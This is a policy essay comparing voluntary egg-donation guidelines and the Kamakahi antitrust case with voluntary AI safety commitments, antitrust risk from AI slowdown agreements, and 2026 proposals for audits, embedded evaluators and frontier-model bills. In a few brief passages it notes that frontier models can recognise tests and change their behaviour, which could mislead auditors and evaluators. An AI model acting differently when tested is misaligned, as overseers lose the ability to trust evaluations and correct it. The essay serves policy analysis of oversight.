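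Economists could try to separate these effects in the chemical industry because they had thousands of plants and emissions data from before the programme began. AI has perhaps twenty developers to compare, and nobody graded them before July 2023. There is also no obvious equivalent of Dow's plant in New Jersey, meaning an outside circumstance that makes a developer more likely to sign without directly affecting its safety practice. Having a head office in the EU probably helped persuade Mistral to sign the code, but it also exposes a company to closer attention from European regulators, which could change its conduct whether or not it signed.

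## Can competitors lawfully agree on limits?

Under American antitrust law, a voluntary standard can be an illegal agreement among competitors, even if its purpose is to protect people. ASRM dropped its $5,000 and $10,000 limits on donor pay in 2016 because egg donors had sued over them. In September 2026, subscribers to AI services sued four AI companies in the same federal district, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow down.

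### How a voluntary standard can break the law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains trade a little, so courts read the Act as banning only unreasonable restraints. They treat a few kinds of agreement, above all price-fixing among competitors, as illegal "per se", so the judge doesn't ask whether the price was fair or whether anybody was harmed. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason". Under that rule, the plaintiff must show that the agreement harms competition, and the defendant can respond by pointing to its benefits.

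Competitors may not agree on a maximum or minimum price, whether they are buying or selling. If every bakery in a town agrees to pay no more than a certain amount for flour, the local millers can't find a bakery there that will pay more. The donors' lawyers argued that fertility clinics and agencies had similarly agreed to limit what they paid donors.

The guidelines were optional, but that is a weak defence because joining a cartel is also voluntary. Courts ask whether competitors committed themselves to the same limit when they would otherwise have decided separately. ASRM and SART conceded that member clinics had agreed to follow the guidelines as a condition of membership. For agencies, the donors' lawyers produced a form signed by one agency's president and a spreadsheet recording whether each agency had returned a "Signed form", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern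 District of California's *Kamakahi v. American Society for Reproductive Medicine et al* (2015). Signing a form made an agency's promise more serious, but it also made the agreement easy to prove.

Courts also limit which benefits can justify a restriction on competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected this defense. A defendant may argue that its rule makes competition work better, but not that competition itself is harmful.

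ASRM therefore had to present its ethical concerns as good for the market. Krawiec (2014) explains in *Egg-Donor Price Fixing and Kamakahi v. American Society for Reproductive Medicine* that ASRM argued a safer and more respectable procedure would encourage more women to donate and more patients to use donated eggs.

Professional bodies had little success using arguments of this kind to defend rules about price. The Supreme Court struck down a minimum fee schedule for lawyers in 1975 and a maximum fee schedule for doctors in 1982. Other rules have been treated more leniently. In 1999 the Court called for a fuller analysis of a dental association's advertising restrictions before they could be ruled unlawful.

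### The donors' case against ASRM

Lindsay Kamakahi filed her suit on April 12, 2011, and Justine Levy filed a similar one that August. Both had donated eggs at SART clinics. A judge combined the cases in March 2012. The donors challenged only the dollar limits, not the rule against trait-based payment. They asked for triple damages, as antitrust law allows, and an order ending the limits.

ASRM and SART asked the court to dismiss the case. The Faculty Lounge's *Sunny Samaritans' Suit Survives* (2013) lists four purposes they gave for the limits: giving donors less reason to hide medical problems, preventing exploitation, protecting respect for human life, and keeping eggs affordable for couples of modest means. They also argued that egg donation competed with other ways women could earn money, such as selling plasma or joining a clinical trial, so clinics could not really control the price.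 Judge Saundra Brown Armstrong found these arguments debatable and let the case continue on March 29, 2013.

On February 3, 2015, Magistrate Judge Joseph Spero allowed thousands of donors to proceed as a group, but only on whether the limits violated the Sherman Act. The group included women who donated since April 2007 through SART's clinics or through agencies that had agreed to follow the guidelines. Spero would not let them claim damages as a group, because their lawyers had no reliable way to show how much each woman had lost.

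Their economist, Hal Singer, tried to estimate the guidelines' effect by comparing what three agencies paid before and after they withdrew in writing from SART's agreement. His estimates were roughly $300 to $940 per donation at one agency, $1,400 at another and $2,800 at the third. The District Court excluded the analysis because nobody could explain the differences or apply the figures to hundreds of other businesses. An agency that withdraws probably does so because it wants to pay more, so these three were unlikely to be typical.

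Singer's comparison is still useful because the published audits of donor recruitment never tracked the same agencies as they joined and left the scheme. It suggests that signing held pay down at some agencies, though perhaps by less at those that stayed. The lawyers could identify only three formal withdrawals, even though at least half of the listed agencies in the 2010 audit seem to have advertised trait-based payment. It was evidently easier to stay on the list and ignore a rule than to resign.

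Kamakahi and Levy could not represent future donors because they did not plan to donate again, according to Top Class Actions' *partial cert granted egg donor price fixing class action*. Chelsey Kimmel and Kristen Wells represented those donors in the settlement, which Spero provisionally approved on March 23, 2016. He recorded in *Kamakahi v. American Society for Reproductive Medicine et al* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2016) that ASRM and SART denied any wrongdoing. The final order followed on August 26.

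ASRM agreed to remove the limits, to stop recommending dollar amounts or ranges, and not to make membership depend on any limit on pay. Its members were still free to give their personal opinions about what donors should earn. The individual plaintiffs received $5,000 each and their lawyers received $1.5 million. Other donors got nothing from the settlement for past donations, but they could still sue separately.

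Kamakahi's lawyers had a strong argument, and ASRM gave up the limits rather than defend them at trial. But the case ended without a ruling on whether the limits were illegal, so it is not a precedent against professional guidelines in general.

### Did the limits protect donors or underpay them?

The best argument for a limit is that a large payment may lead a woman to accept a risk she would otherwise refuse, or to hide an illness in her family that would disqualify her. The long-term risks are also poorly known, so a donor can't weigh them properly. Insoo Hyun, a bioethicist who wrote a report for ASRM, added that without an upper limit the market might displace altruism.

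Krawiec, a law professor who had called the limits price-fixing since 2009, replies that how tempting a payment is depends on how badly someone needs it. A payment capped at $5,000 may still tempt a student with overdue rent, but a well-paid engineer won't apply, so the cap would drive away the women best placed to refuse a bad bargain. This is a good objection to a uniform cap, but it doesn't remove the worry about inducement, because $20,000 would tempt the student even more. Krawiec prefers other protections, such as giving each donor an independent advocate and screening out women who seem desperate for money.

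ASRM also said the limits kept treatment affordable for patients. Krawiec argues instead that paying donors less reduces the supply of eggs, and that patients competing for scarce eggs will pay clinics more, so the clinics keep the money that donors lose. Her argument is standard economics for a buyers' cartel, but she offers no figures on what patients paid.

Some defenders said the limits were harmless because nobody enforced them. Krawiec points out that this defense created a dilemma for ASRM, because limits that had no effect protected no one, and limits that had an effect reduced women's pay. ASRM could have answered that the limits stopped only a few extreme offers, but it would still have conceded that some women earned less.

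The size of the limits was hard to defend from any point of view. The $10,000 ceiling was arbitrary from the start, and ASRM never raised it for inflation. Consumer prices rose nearly 40% between 2000 and 2016, so the ceiling lost more than a quarter of its value even though donors still went through much the same injections and surgery.

In the compliance audits, an agency that paid a donor $12,000 in 2006 counted as a violator, although she may have been better off than a woman who got $5,000 from a compliant clinic. High compliance is good only if the rule is good, and the rules on disclosing risk are much easier to defend than the limits on pay.

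### Pay after the limits

In *Setting the Price of Fertility*, Bailey Sanders, an antitrust lawyer, studied what happened next. Between December 2020 and March 2021, she collected first-time donor pay from programmes' websites, and telephoned or emailed those that didn't publish it. She compared the resulting 506 clinic and agency locations with 284 programmes that Katherine Johnson had surveyed in 2009 and 2010. Where a programme gave a range, Sanders used the highest figure.

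| | 2009–10 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| Average pay for a first donation | $5,280 | $7,292 |
| The same in 2009 dollars | $5,280 | $6,044 |
| Programmes paying more than $5,000 | about 32% | about 72% |
| Programmes paying exactly $10,000 | 1.4% | about 17% |
| Programmes paying more than $10,000 | None | 2.6% |

Average pay rose by about $2,000, or $764 after inflation. Even $764 may be too high, because the article also cites a published average of $5,890 for 2009, which would make the real increase only $154. But agencies tend to pay more than clinics, and they fell from 35% of the first sample to 15% of the second, which would hide some of the increase.

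Comparing the same programmes over time avoids the second problem, and Sanders could do this for 156 of them. About 22% of these had not raised donor pay in a decade, so their donors earned roughly 17% less in real terms. Another 44% had raised it by $2,000 or less.

To test whether removing the limits had caused the rise, Sanders modelled pay in 2009–10 using local incomes, nearby colleges, competition and similar factors, then put the 2020–21 values into that model. It predicted pay much like that of a decade earlier, so something outside the model had raised pay. That could be the end of the limits, but the model also left out inflation, which accounts for about 60% of the rise in the averages. She also found that having many competitors nearby added $416 to a programme's pay in the first period and $936 in the second. This increase is what one would expect if the limits had discouraged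 bidding, but it could be due to chance.

So the limits probably held pay down a little, and removing them changed less than the plaintiffs had hoped. Only 13 of the 506 programmes offered a new donor more than $10,000, and all 13 advertised a pay range, so many of their donors may have received less.

This seems to contradict the 2020 audit by Lake and colleagues, in which half of the advertisements that stated a payment offered more than $10,000. The results probably differ because Sanders recorded pay for a single first donation, whereas advertisements often quote a total for several. One egg bank promised up to $48,000, which a woman could earn only by donating six times at $8,000 each.

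### Why $10,000 outlasted the rule

Sanders thinks the old figures became reference points. In 2009–10, a quarter of programmes paid exactly $5,000. By 2020–21, a new cluster had formed at exactly $10,000, and few programmes paid even $1,000 more, including in California and New York, where competition was fiercest. People in the business may have come to believe that paying more than $10,000 was inappropriate after hearing it from the leading professional society for more than a decade.

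Prices often cluster at round numbers anyway, so the cluster at $10,000 is only suggestive. Perhaps most programmes could also find all the donors they wanted for less. But Sanders describes habits that could keep pay low without any agreement. Many programmes present the payment as thanks for a gift and are wary of women who seem too interested in money. When she asked one clinic about eligibility and pay, it answered the question about eligibility but twice ignored the one about pay. Antitrust law prohibits agreements, so it does not cover a belief that several clinics happen to share.

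If Sanders is right, a voluntary standard can influence behaviour long after anyone is obliged to follow it. The first published number therefore matters, even if it is arbitrary. In AI, a published safety minimum could help developers that had no standard of their own, but it could also lead better developers to do no more than it requires.

### The subscribers' suit against four AI companies

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a proposed class action on September 18, 2026, on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google agreed to develop AI more slowly than they would have under competition, which would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press).

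Most of the alleged coordination happened in public on September 12, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate on slowing down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each publicly agreed that day. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several leading companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked for government support.

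The plaintiffs object to a private agreement between companies. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or even an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argues that leaving safety to self-serving deals between powerful companies is itself dangerous.

Amodei had anticipated the legal problem and wrote that the government should mediate talks between companies or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said of the immediate work, "we do not believe we need to wait for an antitrust exemption".

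These positions are compatible if they concern different activities. Without a waiver, two companies can probably compare methods for testing a model, but agreeing not to release one before a set date is much riskier. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, supports Altman to that extent. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, he thinks existing law leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests.

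Politicians have mostly been hostile to a waiver. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at once, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration accused these companies of "moat-digging", or protecting themselves from rivals, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. However, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports some support in the Senate.

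Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, but a company can sincerely want both a law and permission to talk to its rivals until Congress passes one.

No ruling on the suit appears to have been reported by early December 2026. In the egg donors' case, almost two years passed between the first complaint and the decision to let it continue.

### What the antitrust experts advised

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts how the law should treat AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities for safety. The Chamber is a business lobby and published the answers without names, so they are informed opinions but not a survey of the profession. Most of the experts opposed a formal antitrust exemption but thought government guidance would help.

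Several experts wanted the Department of Justice to issue business review letters, or the FTC to issue advisory opinions. In both cases, a company describes its plan and the agency says whether it thinks the plan is lawful. One expert warned that industries have a long history of presenting anticompetitive standards as safety measures. Another preferred regulation in advance, and thought the major developers had already shown they lacked the right incentives.

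The expert who gave the most probing answer cited the engineers' case of 1978. A regulator that approved a slowdown because the gain in safety outweighed the loss of competition would be making a trade-off that the Supreme Court has arguably ruled out, and that antitrust officials have no special ability to make. The expert still preferred guidance to an exemption, because an agency can withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can amend a law.

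In a business review letter, the Justice Department tells a company how the department intends to act, but the letter doesn't stop anyone else from suing. This weakness of guidance is missing from the published answers. Private plaintiffs brought both the egg donors' suit and the AI suit, so a favorable letter would not have prevented either, but an exemption passed by Congress could have.

### How far the egg donors' case applies to AI

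The AI companies have a better argument that they never made an agreement. ASRM's members had accepted written terms, and SART kept the agencies' signed forms. The evidence against the AI companies is an essay and some approving replies. Competitors can hold the same view, and even announce it on the same day, without committing themselves to each other. Evidence of private talks about dates or limits would make the suit much stronger.

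Damages would also be harder to calculate. The donors' economist could not satisfy the court even though he was studying payments in dollars. A subscriber would have to show which model she would have now if the companies had developed models faster, and what it would be worth to her.

The most important difference is what the alleged agreement limits. ASRM capped what its members paid their suppliers, the egg donors, so clinics or their patients could keep the money that donors did not receive. A limit on dangerous capabilities restrains the companies' own products and may reduce their sales. It is therefore less obviously a way to make money, although it could save the leading companies the expense of racing and keep their rivals behind them.

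A court could still object, because customers benefit when companies compete to improve their products. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American car makers of agreeing to hold back pollution-control equipment, and the companies settled. AI developers would argue that they were delaying something dangerous rather than a remedy, but the engineers' case makes that defence difficult.

The table is a rough guide, and a court would look closely at the details of any real agreement.

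| What competitors do | Likely antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Cap what they all pay suppliers | Very high |
| Agree on when to release models or how fast to improve them | High |
| Agree on a common safety test, with each company deciding what to do about the result | Lower |
| Set their own limits independently | Very low |
| Ask the government together to impose a limit | Very low |
| Obey a limit set by law | Very low |

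Companies may lobby together for a law even if it would reduce competition, because the Supreme Court has protected joint petitions to the government since the 1960s. Encouragement from officials protects companies much less. In 1940, the Court held that oil companies could not excuse price-fixing by showing that government employees had known about it and tacitly approved. A White House request for voluntary commitments would not make every resulting agreement lawful, and a mediator of the kind Amodei suggested might not protect companies without the waiver.

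The Seoul commitments are fairly safe from antitrust challenge because each company chooses its own thresholds, but that freedom is also their main weakness as a safety measure. ASRM's single ceiling on donor pay was much easier for an outsider to check, and for the same reason much easier to attack as price-fixing. ASRM's limit of six donation cycles is also a single number that restricts what women can sell, but Kamakahi and Levy did not challenge it, and it survived the settlement.

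## Which ways of strengthening optional rules would carry over to AI?

People who wanted egg-donation guidelines to work better have proposed or tried four remedies. Someone can check what businesses do, clinics can refuse to work with careless agencies, a professional society can expel offenders, and legislators can require by law what businesses have promised to do. Each remedy has a counterpart in AI, but some would be easier to apply there and others much harder.

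### How the two fields differ

Hundreds of agencies recruit egg donors, while perhaps twenty companies build frontier models. Having so few developers makes checking easier, because a modest team of inspectors could visit them all, but it also makes punishment harder. SART could expel a clinic and lose little, whereas an AI scheme with six members may lose its influence over the most dangerous model if it expels a member.

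Egg donation agencies have to advertise, and anyone can read their advertisements, but a developer's riskiest model may be one that only its own staff use. Rost argues that publishing more information also helps less as systems become more capable. American courts use simple statistical tools to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and trade secrets hide how some of them work, so forced disclosure would solve much of the problem. Frontier models can recognise a test and change their behaviour, so even full access to a model's weights and training logs may not show what it will do in use. Rost concedes that the six cases he compared can't separate the effect of capability from the effect of weak rules, because the most capable systems also have the weakest rules. Still, the difference counts against any remedy that relies on outsiders reading what a company publishes.

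AI can also harm people who never agreed to the risk, such as patients whose hospital loses power in an AI-assisted cyberattack. An egg donor agrees to the procedure, and a clear warning gives her some chance to protect herself. Optional rules are therefore harder to defend in AI. American law on egg donation already follows similar reasoning. It binds clinics where an infection could pass to the recipient or child, but leaves most protection of the donor to guidelines. However, AI developers have a stronger selfish reason to be careful, because a developer that caused a disaster would suffer for it too, while an egg donation agency seldom sees a donor's complications.

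ASRM wrote one guideline for everyone, but each AI developer writes its own framework, so an auditor has to learn a new set of rules at every company. Separate frameworks do let companies try different methods.

Finally, a rule on egg retrieval can last for years because the procedure changes slowly, but AI changes so quickly that even a strong regulator may struggle to keep up. Rost notes that by early 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them in radiology. Most were narrow systems that FDA reviewers could still assess, and none used generative AI. Fast change favours rules that somebody can rewrite quickly. Companies can do this with voluntary rules, although they can also make them less demanding.

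### Checking what businesses do

Levine pointed out in 2010 that SART took listed agencies' word that they complied. He suggested that it at least check their websites, which he thought would cost relatively little. He was right, since even at an hour per site, one person could read the 66 agency websites in Luk and Petrozza's audit in under two working weeks.

A website check would catch excessive pay and missing health warnings, but detecting a donor on her eighth cycle requires medical records. A nurse who ran a clinic's donor programme told Klitzman that she checked records whenever she could get them, which was about 60% of the time. One donor said she had never donated before, but the nurse noticed that she knew too much about the process and expected the injections to be easy. The donor then admitted to an earlier cycle elsewhere. Klitzman proposes that agencies report each year to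 SART or the CDC how many women donated, how often each had done so and what complications they had. These reports would be more useful than a website check, but a register that followed women between agencies would have to identify them, and some donors would object.

The closest AI equivalent to Levine's proposal is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump published on September 29, 2026. ("Super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI in general.) *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signers as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary and covering internal controls, audits and board oversight.

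The original text had no deadlines, but Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the six companies agreed on some with a White House task force in early December. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

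The auditors therefore arrive a month before the standards they are supposed to audit, and have no deadline for finishing. The companies also write the standards, so an auditor might only confirm that a company follows undemanding rules. This may have happened when the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme brought in outside certifiers.

Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's, can see more than an auditor who reads documents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that the company has committed to using embedded evaluators and has begun working with them. They could examine a model that the public never sees, which is comparable to opening a donor's medical file.

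This kind of checking costs much more than reading websites. Few people have the skill, developers want to hire the same people, and anyone given deep access might leak a company's secrets. The best objection is that the evaluators depend on the company. A company that invited them voluntarily can presumably ask them to leave, and an evaluator who hopes to stay may soften a report. An FDA inspector doesn't have this problem, because the clinic can't cancel the visit. A model that recognises tests may also mislead even an honest evaluator.

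### Refusing to deal with careless firms

Agencies can't retrieve eggs, so clinics could put a careless agency out of business by refusing its donors. According to Levine, ASRM's guidelines in 2010 instructed clinics to refuse a donor if an agency or recipient had offered her so much that it could compromise her free choice. Judging by the advertisements he collected, he thought many clinics ignored this instruction. In its 2021 opinion, ASRM says only that refusing is ethical.

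Clinics have a commercial reason not to refuse to work with an agency. Good donors are hard to find, and agencies offer patients photographs and long profiles. One of Klitzman's interviewees described patients who wanted more say over their donor and left for a programme that would work with an agency. A clinic that refuses alone loses patients, while the agency sends its donors elsewhere. Levine also saw that vetting agencies could burden clinics with paperwork, and that if nobody can tell whether other clinics are refusing too, each may decide it is better off accepting the agency's donors.

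Klitzman suggests that ASRM could require agencies to register before they work with its members. Every member clinic would then follow the same rule, so a clinic that refused to work with an unregistered agency would lose fewer patients to its competitors. But a coordinated refusal can raise antitrust problems, and registration achieves little if nobody checks the agencies that register.

Newspapers are gatekeepers too. The University of Washington's student paper, *The Daily*, kept egg-donor advertisements in a separate section and printed an excerpt from ASRM's ethics guidelines at the top. Levine found no other paper that printed an excerpt. Elsewhere he found egg-donor advertisements directly above and below one that recruited young women for "adult videos," a placement that reflected poorly on the industry. He thought SART could ask other papers, at little cost, to follow *The Daily*'s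 example, although he had no evidence on whether the excerpt changed what advertisers offered.

Cloud companies could act as gatekeepers in AI, because most developers can't train or run a large model without renting computing power from them, but some have a financial stake in the developers they would have to refuse. Amazon and Google have invested heavily in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, so each would be refusing a company it partly owns. Refusing a customer can be effective. In January 2021 Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler over posts that encouraged violence, and the site was offline for about a month before it found another host. But Google, Meta and SpaceX have their own data centres, so they depend less on outside hosts. A cloud provider that depends on a developer for revenue is in much the same position as a clinic that depends on agencies for donors.

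Large customers and government buyers could write a safety requirement into their contracts. This would be much easier when several developers sell comparable models than when only one model does what they need. A government buyer may also care more about what a model can do than about how carefully the developer tested it.

Insurers might be more effective, because they routinely charge more for greater risk. An insurer could refuse to cover a developer that rejected outside testing. But this threat matters only if developers expect to pay for the harm they cause. Insurers also have no record of past AI catastrophes to use in setting premiums.

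Amodei describes skilled recruits acting as gatekeepers, a role with no equivalent in egg donation. When candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that, almost without fail, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. He calls this a "Race to the Top". This is one chief executive's account, without figures, and it reflects well on his own company, but the mechanism is plausible because developers compete hard for researchers. Amodei also acknowledges that the method works best for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

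### Taking away membership

Expulsion works only if the member loses something it values. Levine thought SART had some leverage over clinics but little over agencies. There seems to be no public record of SART expelling a clinic or removing an agency for breaking the donor guidelines.

ASRM expelled the doctor responsible for the 2009 octuplets, but he could keep practising until the state revoked his licence. The main objection to expulsion is that a society has no further influence over a business it has expelled and may stop receiving its data, while the business carries on.

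AI developers have even less to lose. Mistral's Seoul framework was seventeen months overdue in July 2026, and nobody had removed the company as a signer. Amazon and Microsoft signed the 2023 White House commitments but not the 2026 accord, and they can sell AI as freely as the companies that signed it. Expulsion from the Frontier Model Forum would embarrass a company, but its customers might not notice.

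A government can make membership worth more by attaching a legal benefit to it. Tennessee now requires clinics to belong to SART for state certification, and the EU gives signers of its code of practice a recognised way to show compliance. A similar arrangement for the 2026 accord might reserve some federal contracts for companies that pass their audits. The government would then have fewer suppliers to choose from, and an industry club would gain power over who can compete, so officials would need to watch how the club used that power.

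### Turning the promise into law

Levine considered a legal limit on donor pay, starting at perhaps $8,000 or $10,000 and rising with inflation. It would have applied to agencies and couples as well as clinics, and because legislators would have set it, it would have avoided the antitrust problem that later ended ASRM's own limits. He also noted that laws banning or strictly limiting payment, like those in Britain and Canada, generally leave patients with fewer donated eggs and may encourage a black market or send patients abroad.

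He would have supported the limit only if research showed that highly paid donors were being exploited, and in 2010 that worry was still largely hypothetical. His condition was sensible for donor pay, because a mistaken limit reduces what women earn for donating. It suits AI less well, because if the feared harm is an engineered epidemic, legislators who wait for proof will act too late to prevent it.

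Klitzman's proposals concern agencies more than prices. States could license agency owners or key employees, and either the states or the federal government could make agencies register, report data and obtain certification. These measures would cover businesses that only find and introduce donors, which the FDA's rules leave out. California's neglected law on donor advertisements suggests that someone would also need to enforce them.

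California has done something similar for AI by making large developers follow their own safety frameworks. The details are still developing, and Ziosi (2026) argues in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* that how the state carries out the law will matter elsewhere in the United States and abroad. The accord could also become binding, since the White House was considering whether to make it so when the companies signed, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

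### The proposals of late 2026

Amodei's plan for federal legislation, published on November 30, has five parts: mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can be used to build better AI, and government power over the pace of the most advanced work. Under those limits, a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The plan would provide verification and give it legal force. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable.

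Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the plan met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture". Capture means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Anthropic already works with embedded evaluators, for instance, so a law requiring them would cost it less than it would cost a rival starting from nothing.

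Egg donation partly supports the charge, because the clinics' own professional society set a ceiling on what clinics paid donors. But the ceiling saved the society's members money, while Amodei's plan would slow Anthropic down and let the government block its training runs. A proposal can also be right even if it benefits its author. The greater danger is that the companies will write the details, which also worries people who want regulation. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but he doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

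Sacks would rely on product liability instead of a system of government approval, according to Constantin (2026), *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He said in September that ensuring safety was up to the developers, and that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Under product liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes. The government needs no inspectors, and the leading companies don't get to write a standard that shuts out newcomers. But liability helps only when victims can trace the harm and the company can afford to pay. A donor who falls ill twenty years later would struggle to prove the cause, and a developer could go bankrupt long before compensating the victims of a catastrophe.

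OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a different proposal on the same day as Amodei. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). This would give AI a common standard like ASRM's, which would make verification easier. Without a law behind it, the agreement would also carry antitrust risk, because competitors would be agreeing to restrict their products.

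They suggest using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the actual next words probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*). A model that gives every correct word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives each a one-in-two chance has a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so the limit would be a minimum perplexity.

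Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A developer near the floor could make its model slightly worse at predicting text without reducing its dangerous capabilities. Kaplan also warned that the floor would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for results and can improve its skills without improving its perplexity.

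The same thing can happen to a simple limit in egg donation. One advertisement in Levine's collection offered $18,000 to $24,000 for six donations, or at most $4,000 each, which is well below ASRM's ceiling. Six was also the recommended maximum. The advertiser stayed within both limits while recruiting a woman for all six cycles before anyone knew how her body would respond to one.

Congress has three serious bills before it. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None would override stronger state laws.

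The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The original bipartisan version, from July, set different duties for developers of different sizes and required independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's revised version relies on independent organisations to verify companies' work but sets no binding federal safety standards, so it risks repeating the chemical industry's experience with audits.

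Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses independent verifiers, but a developer would need the regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model. No developer could avoid this requirement by finding another cloud provider or customer. However, it would delay releases, including those of models that turn out to be safe.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to the FDA's approach. It would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally, and would hold the models to government standards. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions that affected third parties, which would give insurers a reason to take an interest. The government could also limit how fast a developer's models improved. Most of this would take effect only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could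 issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

| Proposal | Remedy it would supply | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Verification, by auditors the companies hire | No date for finishing and no legal force |
| Amodei's plan | Verification, backed by law | Only an outline so far |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | A common standard that outsiders could verify | Depends on rivals agreeing, and on a disputed measure |
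| FRONTIER Act | Verification, backed by law | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | A government gatekeeper | Does not have the government test models itself |
| SAFE AI Act | Verification and liability, backed by law | Most measures wait 18 months |

The present Congress has only weeks left, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce their bills in January. Democrats will then control both chambers and could pass a bill, though the White House may not welcome it, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

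### The case for keeping rules optional

Speed is the most obvious advantage. The six companies signed the White House accord in September and had dates for their first steps about nine weeks later. Saxena found that none of the AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei also describes the political system as very slow, and writes that in four years AI has gone from hardly producing one sensible line of code to doing most of the programming at the big AI companies. The SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay is more than a third of those four years.

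Another argument for optional rules is that the people who write them tend to know more about the subject than legislators. Most of the people who best understand how frontier models fail work for the companies that build them, just as the doctors on ASRM's committees knew more about embryos than members of Congress did. If a legislator tried to specify a test for dangerous biological knowledge, the test might well be out of date before the law took effect.

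Optional rules also leave room to experiment, as developers did with safety frameworks. Embedded evaluators are now getting a similar trial. If they prove useless or leak secrets, a company can drop them far more easily than Congress can repeal a law requiring them.

The strongest argument against turning optional rules into law is that a poor rule then becomes harder to remove. If Congress had copied ASRM's arbitrary $10,000 ceiling into a statute in 2000, the ceiling might still be in force. Lindsay Kamakahi could not have used antitrust law to remove it, because that law doesn't forbid limits that Congress imposes.

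Something similar nearly happened with AI. In June 2026, Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte released a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. Roll Call reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Six months later, Trahan's own bill left stronger state laws in place. If the draft had passed in June, states would have been bound by a compromise that Trahan moved away from within six months.

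These arguments make a much stronger case against legislators writing the technical tests than for leaving everything to companies. An inspector's right to enter a building and read the records doesn't go out of date the way a perplexity limit might within a year. The FDA's rules let clinics write their own procedures and still let inspectors read them. A company that can strengthen a voluntary rule in nine weeks can also weaken it just as fast.
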